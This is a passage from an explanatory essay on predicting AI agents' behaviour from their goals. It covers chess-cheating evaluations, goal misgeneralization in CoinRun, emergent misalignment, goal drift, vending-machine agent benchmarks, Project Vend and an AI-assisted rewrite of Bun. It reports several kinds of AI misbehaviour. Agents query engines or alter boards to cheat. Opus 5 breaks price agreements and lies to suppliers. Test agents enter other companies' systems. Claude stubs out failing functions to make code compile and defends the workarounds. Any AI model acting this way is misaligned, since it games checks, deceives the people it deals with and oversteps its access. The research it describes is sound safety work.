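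*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 2026 chess experiment by Dean Valentine to test the effect of wording. An agent plays an unnamed opponent, which is actually Stockfish, on a computer where it can also use a chess engine. Asking the engine for a move during the game counts as cheating. Valentine wrote in the prompt that the test measured the ability to beat the best chess algorithms. *CheatBench* changed that one sentence to say that the test measured chess ability "with other players".

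OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra asked the engine for help in 90 per cent of runs with the original sentence and 15 per cent with the new one. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 30 per cent to zero. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, but GPT-6 Astra's drop from 18 runs to 3 is too large to put down to chance. Phan and colleagues argue that the original sentence sets a goal no agent can achieve through its own play, and so leaves it unclear what the agent should do instead. The same criticism applies to Palisade's instruction to beat Stockfish.

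Some models also cheat when they could win honestly. In their own tests, Phan and colleagues chose chess and Go positions that the agent could win, and told it that the game was part of a tournament to evaluate its playing ability. They did not explicitly forbid help from an engine. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never tried to cheat, but GPT-6 Astra tried in 25 per cent of games, GPT-6 Sol in 82 per cent and Grok 4.7 in all of them.

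Joerg's advice works for only some of these models. When the researchers added "Don't cheat!" to the chess prompt, GPT-6 Astra completely stopped trying to cheat, but Gemini 3.8 Flash still tried in about 87 per cent of games. The software that connects a model to its tools also affects how often it tries to cheat. Muse Spark 1.3 tried in 50 per cent of board games with its own developer's software and in 94 per cent with a general-purpose alternative, while the same kind of change lowered Kimi K3's rate from 31 per cent to 14.

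In a two-week research project, Gerson and Aditya adapted Palisade's setup to give models an honest alternative to losing. They tested GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro at chess and at tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board, where a player needs four in a row. In the tic-tac-toe version, a win added 10 points and a draw or loss subtracted 1. At any time the model could trade points for a hint showing the best next move, and the researchers varied how many points a hint required.

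All three models cheated more as the price of hints rose. At 11 points they almost never bought one, since a win with a single hint would leave them at −1, the same as a loss. Smaller models such as o3-mini often bought hints even at that price. The three stronger models therefore gave some weight to how a hint would affect their score, which makes their behavior easier to predict from their goal.

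However, the models were not only trying to score points. Cheating carried no penalty, so a model trying only to maximize points would always have cheated and never bought a hint. Gerson and Aditya could not explain why the models bought hints, but suggest they may be somewhat reluctant to cheat. If so, the reluctance varies, since Gemini 3 Pro was the most likely to cheat and GPT-5 the least. Both GPT-5 and o3 also cheated more after losing a practice game than after winning one, but just telling o3 that it had lost made little difference.

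Asking a model whether it has cheated is an unreliable way to find out. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) questioned models that had tried to cheat. They did not always admit it, and they described it as wrong in fewer than half of cases. In some cases they may have misunderstood what the task allowed.

Most of these later results count all attempts to cheat, including failed ones, so they are better evidence of what a model will try than of who will win. Forecasting the winner also requires knowing how often the attempts succeed. In Palisade's tests, o1-preview tried to cheat far more often than it succeeded.

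### Closed and rich domains

The organisers of a chess contest can also enforce the rules. In *Game Arena* (2026), language models play 40 games against each opponent, half as White, and the software checks every move. It doesn't tell a model which moves are legal, but a model that keeps proposing illegal ones loses the game. Since no model can make an illegal move on the board, a forecast of the result based on playing strength has a fair chance of being right.

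Chess is a closed domain, like tic-tac-toe, when nothing outside the board can affect the game, although it has far too many possible games to search them all. A rich domain is also too large to search fully, and what we know about how it works doesn't let us rule out unexpected ways of reaching a result.

A game of chess between two people in a room is a rich domain. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win one without finding better moves. A player could annoy the opponent, bribe them with candy, drug them or shoot them. The player could also move pieces while the opponent looks away, pay the referees, or tamper with the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. The last item is to achieve the purpose of winning in some entirely different way. The article calls almost all real problems rich because most things in the world affect many others.

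People who design tests can also be wrong about which actions are available. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) describes disclosures by both developers that agents under test had reached the internet and entered other companies' systems. According to the disclosures, OpenAI's did so in an attempt to cheat on an evaluation, and Anthropic's did so after a mistake in setting up the tests.

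Extra actions can change the result without any cheating. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that could write tools and keep them for later games. Playing Black against Stockfish at level 8 on a scale from 0 to 20, it first chose its own moves, gave away a pawn and lost. In a later game at the same level, a chess engine the model had written picked every move and won by checkmate on move 42. These are only two games, but a forecaster who judged the model by the moves it chose itself would have been badly wrong about the second.

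### Whether open rules make a win more predictable

One view is that a capable agent's success becomes easier to predict in a rich domain, where there are more options. An agent can ignore options that don't help it, and a more intelligent agent should find more of the ones that do. A bad position also matters less. A player who starts without a queen may be unable to win on the board, but could still bribe the opponent to resign. If this view is right, handicap games understate how well a very capable agent would do outside them, because the rules exclude its other ways of winning.

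Palisade's results partly support this. Stockfish was much better at chess but could only choose moves, whereas o1-preview could also use the computer. This helped the weaker chess player because skill at using the computer now mattered. Arbital makes the related point that an AI that searches among options people rarely consider can be unpredictable even if it is less competent overall.

R1 had the same access but never managed to win. More options help an agent only if it can use them, and the opponent may gain options too. At a real board, the opponent can call the arbiter or bribe the arbiter first. Unusual plans may also depend on long chains of events that even a very capable planner cannot foresee. The argument is strongest when one side is better at nearly everything and the other can do little in response, as with Stockfish and the changed board.

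Another view is that in a rich domain "it wins" may no longer describe a definite event. In tournament chess, anyone can check afterwards whether Kasparov won. When o1-preview changed the board and Stockfish resigned, the computer could record a win, but an arbiter would have disqualified o1-preview. Klein points out that one of the positions that models substituted for the real one is a draw under the rules of chess, if the study printed it correctly. If a forecaster can decide afterwards which kind of win to count, the forecast can hardly fail, so it is not very informative.

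This problem comes from not knowing what counts as the result, rather than from an unexpected method alone. In an Arbital example, someone shows a drawing of an air conditioner to a person from the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. The person would not recognise it as a solution, because they lack the knowledge to see why it works. But they could say beforehand that they wanted a cool house, and could feel afterwards whether they had one. So their forecast that a cleverer person will cool the house is clear, even though they could never have listed this method.

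A forecaster can do the same for chess by naming the event in advance. "The computer will record a loss for Stockfish" and "an arbiter who saw everything would award the game to the model" are separate forecasts. For o1-preview, the first came true in about 6 per cent of trials, and the second probably never did. To choose between them, the forecaster has to know which event the agent is trying to bring about, which may differ from the one its developers meant it to pursue.

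## The CoinRun agent that ignored the coin

Developers tend to assume that an AI agent's goal is whatever they rewarded it for. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used a simple video game to show that this assumption can fail even when training seems to have gone well.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to measure how well trained agents handle levels they have never seen. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to a single coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps using reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to reward. The agent became good at reaching the coin, which always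 lay against the right-hand wall.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it usually went past the coin to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one its training was meant to teach. Other writers had discussed the danger since at least 2016, and Rohin Shah and colleagues named it, but Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate it in experiments.

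An observer who knew only the reward would have predicted that the agent would end up at the coin. In the training levels, that prediction would have been correct whenever the character survived. The prediction that the agent would end up at the right-hand wall would have been correct in exactly the same levels, so the observer could not have learned from any number of training successes which prediction to trust once the coin moved.

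In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, so the forecast from the reward was right more often than not, but mostly by luck. A character that made random rightward moves and jumps got the coin in 55.50 per cent of levels, because the coin was often in its path. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better only because it was better at staying alive. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues instead compared their agent with a character for which the coin was invisible. Their agent missed the coin slightly less often, so the coin may have influenced it a little.

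After the agent ran past the coin, it was still unclear whether it was heading for the end wall or simply moving right. The training method uses one part of the network to choose actions and another to estimate how much reward is still to come. The estimates were highest next to the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. Anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from the reward estimates would have expected it to stop at the wall.

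### Moving the coin during training

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in the test. Placing it randomly in more levels raised that likelihood further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level, and it then went for coins anywhere in a level.

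This remedy takes little effort, but the developer has to notice beforehand that the coin and the right-hand end always go together. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests a more automatic approach, which concentrates training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In those levels, the intended goal and its substitute are likely to lead to different behavior.

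Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm to derive two possible goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end, from unrewarded images of the new levels. The 100,000 training levels had not settled which goal was intended, so a person looked at one typical image for each and picked the coin. After further training on that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels.

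### Why behaviour does not settle the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the set of all rewards for which a given behaviour is optimal. This set always includes a reward of zero for everything, because every action is then equally good. They therefore looked for a reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

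Both candidate goals in CoinRun fit the agent's behavior in the training levels. Watching the agent in more varied levels rules one of them out. In general, an observer can narrow the set of possible goals by watching an agent in many environments, but this assumes that the agent always chooses the best actions for its goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward plus a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes any mistakes and biases. They prove that any reward can fit any behaviour, because you can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the behaviour you observed.

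Suppose a robot in a hallway always goes through the blue door on the right, never the red door on the left. Let R be a reward of 1 for the blue door and 0 for the red one. The robot might have reward R and a good planner that picks the option with the highest reward. It might instead have reward −R and a perverse planner that picks the option with the lowest reward, which is the blue door at −1 rather than the red one at 0. Or it might have no reward and a fixed habit of turning right.

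| Explanation | What the observer saw | If someone swaps the doors | If someone installs a good planner instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good planner, reward R | Blue door | Blue door | Blue door |
| Perverse planner, reward minus R | Blue door | Blue door | Red door |
| Habit of turning right, no reward | Blue door | Red door | Either door |

Swapping the doors shows whether the robot is acting out of habit, because a robot that always turns right will now go through the red door. But no change to the hallway can distinguish the good planner from the perverse one, since the two reversals cancel out in every situation. These two explanations lead to different forecasts only if the planner changes and the reward stays the same. That is a serious problem for predictions about future AI systems, which often assume that a later version will pursue the current system's apparent goal with better planning.

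Milder versions of the problem are common, though nobody would seriously propose the perverse explanation for a real robot. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. If someone offers a high price for chocolate, you can't tell from the price alone whether they really want it or the number misled them.

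Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably solve this. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and its reward. Adding two minus signs barely lengthens a program, so the perverse explanation is about as simple as the good one. A planner that just repeats the observed behaviour is among the simplest. They also argue, without proving it, that a realistic account of a person's goals and biases would be more complex than that. Their results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one that gives the right answer a very short name.

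People can work out each other's goals and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and which mistakes are normal, and that they can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone. These assumptions are less reliable when applied to a trained network. A person watching CoinRun naturally assumes that the coin is the point of the game, but the agent had no particular reason to treat it that way.

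### Whether a goal that predicts well is good enough

One reply comes from Dennett's intentional stance. In the hallway, we predict the same actions whether we assume the robot is a good planner or a perverse one, so someone who only wants to predict the robot can use whichever assumption is easier. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, goes further and argues that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail by treating it as rational really does have beliefs and desires. On this view, we are justified in attributing a goal if doing so lets us predict behaviour well, and there is no deeper fact about the goal that we have missed.

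The reply works well for familiar conditions. In the training levels of CoinRun, an observer could successfully predict the agent's behaviour by assuming that it wants the coin. Assuming that it wants to go right would work equally well, but the two assumptions lead to different predictions when the coin moves. Because both were equally successful in training, the observer can't use that success to choose between them. An observer following Dennett's method would at first favour the wrong one, since the method is to attribute the desires a system ought to have, given its purpose.

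The observer can change the description after it fails. Dennett noted in his 1971 essay that when such a prediction is wrong, we usually revise our view of what the agent knows or wants before we doubt its rationality. Someone who saw the agent run past the coin could switch to "it wants to go right" and would then have correctly predicted all 114 trials with the permeable wall. But they could switch only after seeing the first failure, and with a dangerous system that may be too late.

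In the same essay, Dennett also suggests how far we can trust the stance. He imagines creatures on a distant planet and argues that we could predict their behaviour because natural selection would have fitted them to respond well to "the more common event-types in this environment". Training selects behaviour in a similar way. The coin never appeared in the middle of a level during CoinRun's training, so that selection gave no reason to expect the agent to respond well when it did.

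Dennett's strongest point is that patterns of belief and desire often hold when circumstances change, as when the friend driving to the airport finds a road closed and takes another. We should be more confident in a goal that has let us predict behaviour correctly through many kinds of change than in one that has only done so many times under similar conditions. CoinRun's levels varied enormously in their obstacles, but the coin was always in the same place, so testing the agent on another 100,000 such levels would have added almost no evidence that it was pursuing the coin.

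### How training carries over to new situations

More recently, researchers have tried to predict what an agent will do outside its training instead of assuming that it will pursue the reward. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes. Some agents had one target, while others had two in succession. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

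Training had given the agents no reason to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects, but they mostly did. Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, as if the objects were chess players competing to be chosen. Scores based on three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted, for 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, which object the agent would reach more often.

They could also predict these preferences from an agent's training history. Their method worked on agents trained on two targets even though they had fitted it only to agents trained on one. These agents often kept some preference for features of their first target after training moved to the second, so a forecast based only on the latest reward would have missed part of what they pursued.

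The patterns may not hold for other agents. Shape usually mattered more than colour in Brown and Young's mazes, but colour mattered more to an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line. When they gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time.

Language models can also change in ways that are hard to guess from their training task. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a 2025 result by Betley and colleagues. After training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, a model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. When the training presented the same code as material for a security course, this mostly did not happen. An observer who looked only at the code could not have predicted the difference.

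How far such behaviour spreads is partly predictable. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five language models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave it on that subject and on others, such as home repairs. They rescaled the rates to spread out values near 0 and 100 per cent. For each pair of subjects, the results from all five models then fell close to one straight line. The same was true of models trained to flatter users.

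To test the line as a forecast, the researchers predicted each model's results from those of the other models. The median R² was 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe advice, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Some models broke the pattern. For example, training on extreme sports increased unsafe medical advice much more slowly in OLMo-3-7B than in the other four models. Training only the last three layers of a network also made unsafe advice spread less, so a forecaster needs to know how the developers trained the model.

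Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before this kind of training helped predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterwards. This may give developers some warning before they train a model. But Mukherjee and colleagues' line can't forecast behaviour in a situation where nobody has tested any model, because it requires results from other models on the new subject.

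In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model to give misleading test results. They taught a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the opposite. The questions were the same apart from the label, and at first the model used each character about half the time. The researchers then rewarded it for correct answers to questions labelled A. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on those questions but fell from 40 per cent to zero on questions labelled B.

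The model could still answer the questions, but it now always answered as Alice. A developer who tested it only on questions labelled A would have seen only improvement. Because the researchers designed the model to fail this way, the experiment doesn't show how often such failures happen by accident.

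## Language-model agents running a shop and rewriting software

A language-model agent usually gets its goal from written instructions, so a forecaster at least knows what somebody asked it to do. A chess game usually ends within about a hundred moves, but running a business or translating a large program takes thousands of steps, and the agent can go wrong at any of them. The stated goal is therefore much more likely to predict the result if something catches the agent's mistakes.

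### A simulated vending machine

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a language model runs a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It searches the web for wholesalers, orders goods by email and sends instructions to a second agent, which fills the machine, sets the prices and collects the cash. Simulated customers buy less when prices rise, and sales also vary with the weather and the day of the week. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

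Each model had five runs. One person who had never seen the task had a single run of five hours.

| Player | Average final score | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human | $844 | (one run only) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the highest average net worth, counting unsold stock, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs. o3-mini did so in four, but its average was less than half as high. In its best run, Sonnet tracked its stock and daily sales and found that it sold more at weekends, which the human player had missed.

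Most of the collapses began with the same small mistake. An agent received an email with the expected delivery date of its order, and on the morning of that date it assumed the goods had arrived, although they might not come until later in the day. It told the second agent to fill the machine, and the second agent reported an error. A person would have waited or checked again in the afternoon.

Sonnet wrongly concluded that ten days without sales would end the business, and announced that it was closing. When the $2 fee continued, it wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. o3-mini started typing its commands as ordinary text, which had no effect, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened its supplier with legal action and shortened the deadline from 30 days to one second. A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up, but hundreds of messages later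 it reread a delivery email, found that the goods had arrived and started selling.

In these runs the goal was clear, and Sonnet's other runs showed that it could make a profit. The forecast failed on the sixth premise, that the behaviour serves the goal, because a single false belief about a delivery led Sonnet to stop doing anything that could earn money.

Backlund and Petersson considered whether the agents ran out of memory. An agent could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of its history, though it could also keep notes. But Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after that memory was full, and GPT-4o mini did worse when it had more memory. Removing the daily fee didn't help GPT-4o mini either, and the model seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day.

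### Higher scores, by dishonest means

Those models are now old, and the test has become harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a successor from the same developer, Andon Labs, that lasts a full simulated year and averages each model's score over five runs. The agent still starts with $500. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* lists new difficulties, including suppliers who charge unreasonable prices, late deliveries and customers who want refunds.

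In another version, several agents compete, each with its own vending machine. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test of three recent models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, on a busy simulated street in San Francisco. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. This can't be compared directly with the 2025 scores because the rules changed, but it is a large sum for such a business.

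The models could email one another and soon began coordinating their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. According to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), Opus 5 agreed to fix prices while secretly lowering its own, broke 11 agreements in all and lied to suppliers. Someone who predicted only that Opus 5 would make money would have been right, but a business owner would probably also want to know how.

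A high average also doesn't show whether some runs collapsed. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of vending agents, notes that final results alone explain little about why an agent succeeds or fails, so it also measures how well the agent runs each site and how its performance changes over time.

### A real shop in an office

Anthropic and Andon Labs also tried the task with real goods and customers. In early 2025 they put Claude Sonnet 3.7, which they called Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes part of its instructions, which told it to "generate profits" by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

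Claudius lost money. Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures* reports that Claudius repeatedly set the wrong prices and invented an account on the payment service Venmo. Employees talked it into selling novelty tungsten cubes at a large loss. On 1 April it insisted it could deliver products in person while wearing a blazer, and sent panicked messages to building security. Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius", although the agent had been good at finding suppliers for unusual requests. The company thought better tools and models could fix most of the failures.

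A second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), largely supported that view. The Decoder reports that the shop moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5 and opened branches in New York and London. Claudius also got customer-management software, better information about its stock and a second AI agent as its chief executive. CalcSnippets' *Project Vend's Phase Two* says Claudius gave about 80 per cent fewer discounts once it had this manager. Anthropic's text, reposted in MarketNews' *Project Vend* (2026), says weeks with a negative profit margin were "largely eliminated".

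It is hard to tell which change helped most because, as IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out, the model, instructions, tools and roles all changed at the same time. The shop was still some way from being well run. At one point it had reached only $2,649 of its $15,000 third-quarter target, and The Decoder reports that people could still manipulate it and that it still made legal mistakes.

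Claudius's goal was to make a profit in both phases, so a forecaster who knew only the goal could not have predicted that the first phase would lose money and the second would mostly avoid losses. The results also depended on the customers, who were employees who enjoyed finding out what they could talk Claudius into, much as Pelrine learned how to beat KataGo. An agent that did well with ordinary customers might still have sold these employees the cubes.

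### Whether an agent keeps its goal

Sonnet closed its simulated business because it thought the business had failed, so it may still have wanted a profit. An agent can also gradually start to pursue a different goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) call this goal drift, and they tried to measure it separately from incompetence in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*.

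The researchers gave agents a goal in their instructions and then put them under pressure to depart from it. In some tests, the environment contained a competing goal. In others, the agent first had to pursue a different goal as a means to its own, and the researchers checked whether it switched back. They compared the agent's later choices with a neutral baseline, so that choices it would have made without pressure did not count as drift.

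Every agent drifted more when the task was long, required it to adapt and included adversarial pressure. The amount of drift varied greatly between agents of different ability. Part of the cause seems to be that an agent increasingly continues the pattern of its own earlier actions as the record of a run grows. If it has spent a long time on the intermediate goal, the record is full of examples of pursuing that goal, and the original instruction is far back in it.

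*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up that builds on the same code, also concludes that pressure from an agent's context can undermine its goal. A forecaster should therefore check the second premise, that the goal stays the same, both at the start of a long task and during it, by looking at what the agent has done as well as its instructions.

### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

A software project in May 2026 went much better. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many kinds of memory error. Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig and that rewriting it by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. With a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, he did it in 11 days for around $165,000. Sumner works for Anthropic,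 which bought Bun in December 2025.

Before the rewrite, he spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in the old code should look in Rust, and he tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the busiest times, about 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel. One copy wrote a piece of code, and at least two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

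When Claude had translated every file, none of the program worked. The compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, found about 16,000 errors. Claude fixed these and then ran Bun's existing tests, which contain more than a million checks. Sumner could reuse the tests because they were written in TypeScript and did not depend on the language Bun itself was written in. In the two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms.

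Nobody could have predicted the million or so lines that Claude added, and a second attempt would surely have produced different ones. But any version that passed the tests had to behave like the old Bun in more than a million specific ways. Claude could use each failed test to see where to look, and the work continued until none failed. A forecaster therefore only needed to predict whether Claude could eventually fix every failure, not what code it would write.

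Sumner did not expect the rewrite to work, and changed his mind only after a few days, when a large share of the tests began to pass. Those results gave him good reason to be confident before the project was finished, but the owner of a vending machine may have no comparable evidence until the money is gone.

The checks also needed supervision. When Sumner asked Claude to make all the code compile, it replaced some of the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. This satisfied the request without fixing the functions, much like the specification gaming in the chess experiments. Claude also wrote long comments defending its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. Before merging, he also confirmed that the tests were running and that none were skipped.

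### What the tests missed

The new version had 19 known regressions, which are things that worked in the old Bun but no longer did. Most came from code that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a check in the old code also added a file to a list. Rust removes checks of that type from the finished program, so the file never reached the list and a feature for web developers sometimes broke. The fault did not appear in the version developers use for debugging.

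In another case, Claude had put in a temporary number and never replaced it. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The tests evidently didn't include a project that large.

Passing tests are evidence only about the behaviour they exercise. Sumner's team therefore added 11 rounds of security review by an AI tool and a system that feeds varied inputs to Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files. After 100 billion runs, the system had led to around 15 fixes. The team has repaired all 19 regressions, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one.

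By July 2026 the Rust version was running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Willison (2026) found its file names in the copy on his computer and estimated that it was in use on millions of devices. Sumner says that startup became 10 per cent faster on Linux but that hardly anyone noticed the change otherwise.

### How errors add up over many steps

A simple calculation shows why long tasks are difficult and why checking makes such a difference. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, errors are independent, and a single uncorrected error ruins the task. Its chance of completing 100 steps is

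0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

For 1,000 steps, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

Suppose a check after each step catches 90 per cent of errors, and the agent redoes the step until the check passes. Each attempt has a 0.001 chance (0.01 × 0.1) of containing an error that the check misses, and a 0.009 chance (0.01 × 0.9) of containing one that it catches. The accepted version is therefore wrong with probability 0.001 / (1 − 0.009), or about 0.00101, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to about 90 per cent.

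| Errors caught at each step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

In this model, catching nine errors out of ten lets the agent take about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success, even though it is no better at any individual step.

In practice, an agent may repeat the same mistake on each attempt, and a reviewer that is a copy of the author may miss the same errors. This is one reason the compiler and the tests mattered so much to Sumner, since neither depends on Claude's judgement. Many errors also do no lasting harm; for example, a shopkeeper who overprices a drink today can lower the price tomorrow.

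Vending-Bench shows another way the calculation can fail. The agents received an accurate signal that something was wrong when the second agent reported that the goods were missing, but they misunderstood it, and one mistake then made the next more likely. Correcting errors requires both an accurate signal and an agent that can interpret it.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how AI agents' success falls as tasks get longer, and explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR first estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the agent's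 predicted chance of success is 50 per cent, and the 80 per cent horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80 per cent. Both horizons refer to the time a skilled person would need, not to how long an agent can work on its own. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports 50 per cent horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, about 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 could do some of METR's hardest tasks. METR later added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) gives an 80 per cent horizon of 4 hours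 for that model. It also cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that puts the best models of late 2026 at 30 to 40 hours.

Someone who wants to be nearly certain of a result needs a much higher threshold. If every hour of a task carried the same risk of failure, an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours would have an 80 per cent horizon of just under 4 hours and a 99 per cent horizon of about 10 minutes. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more very short tasks.

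In practice, the risk of failure varies widely between tasks. METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, where its overall success rate is roughly half. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If each run were a fair coin toss, the agent would succeed all six times on only 1 task in 64. For most of these tasks, a forecaster who has seen one attempt can predict the next much better than the overall success rate would suggest.

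The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

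Naam's main objection is that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI, he finds an 80 per cent success rate on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap between these results and METR's comes from how METR measures human time, because its testers are new to each task and an expert who knew the project might be up to ten times faster. Naam calculates that a large gap remains after accounting for this. METR itself says that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of using an automatic score.

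In its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR tries to cover more of this kind of work. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models continued to improve exponentially on some tasks but remained weaker on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by checking its answers automatically, but this is much harder for a choice of research direction, because nobody may know for months whether it was a good one.

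## The money pump and whether capable agents must be coherent

To predict a result from an agent's goal, a forecaster has to assume that the agent's choices serve one goal. Experiments so far give that assumption mixed support. The theoretical argument for it is that an agent with conflicting preferences will keep losing things it values, and that a capable agent would not let that happen. If this is right, the assumption becomes safer as agents become more capable.

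The argument concerns preference coherence, which means having preferences that fit together well enough to be described as maximising one utility function. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent wants more. (Whether an agent repeats the same mistakes from one attempt to the next is a different property.)

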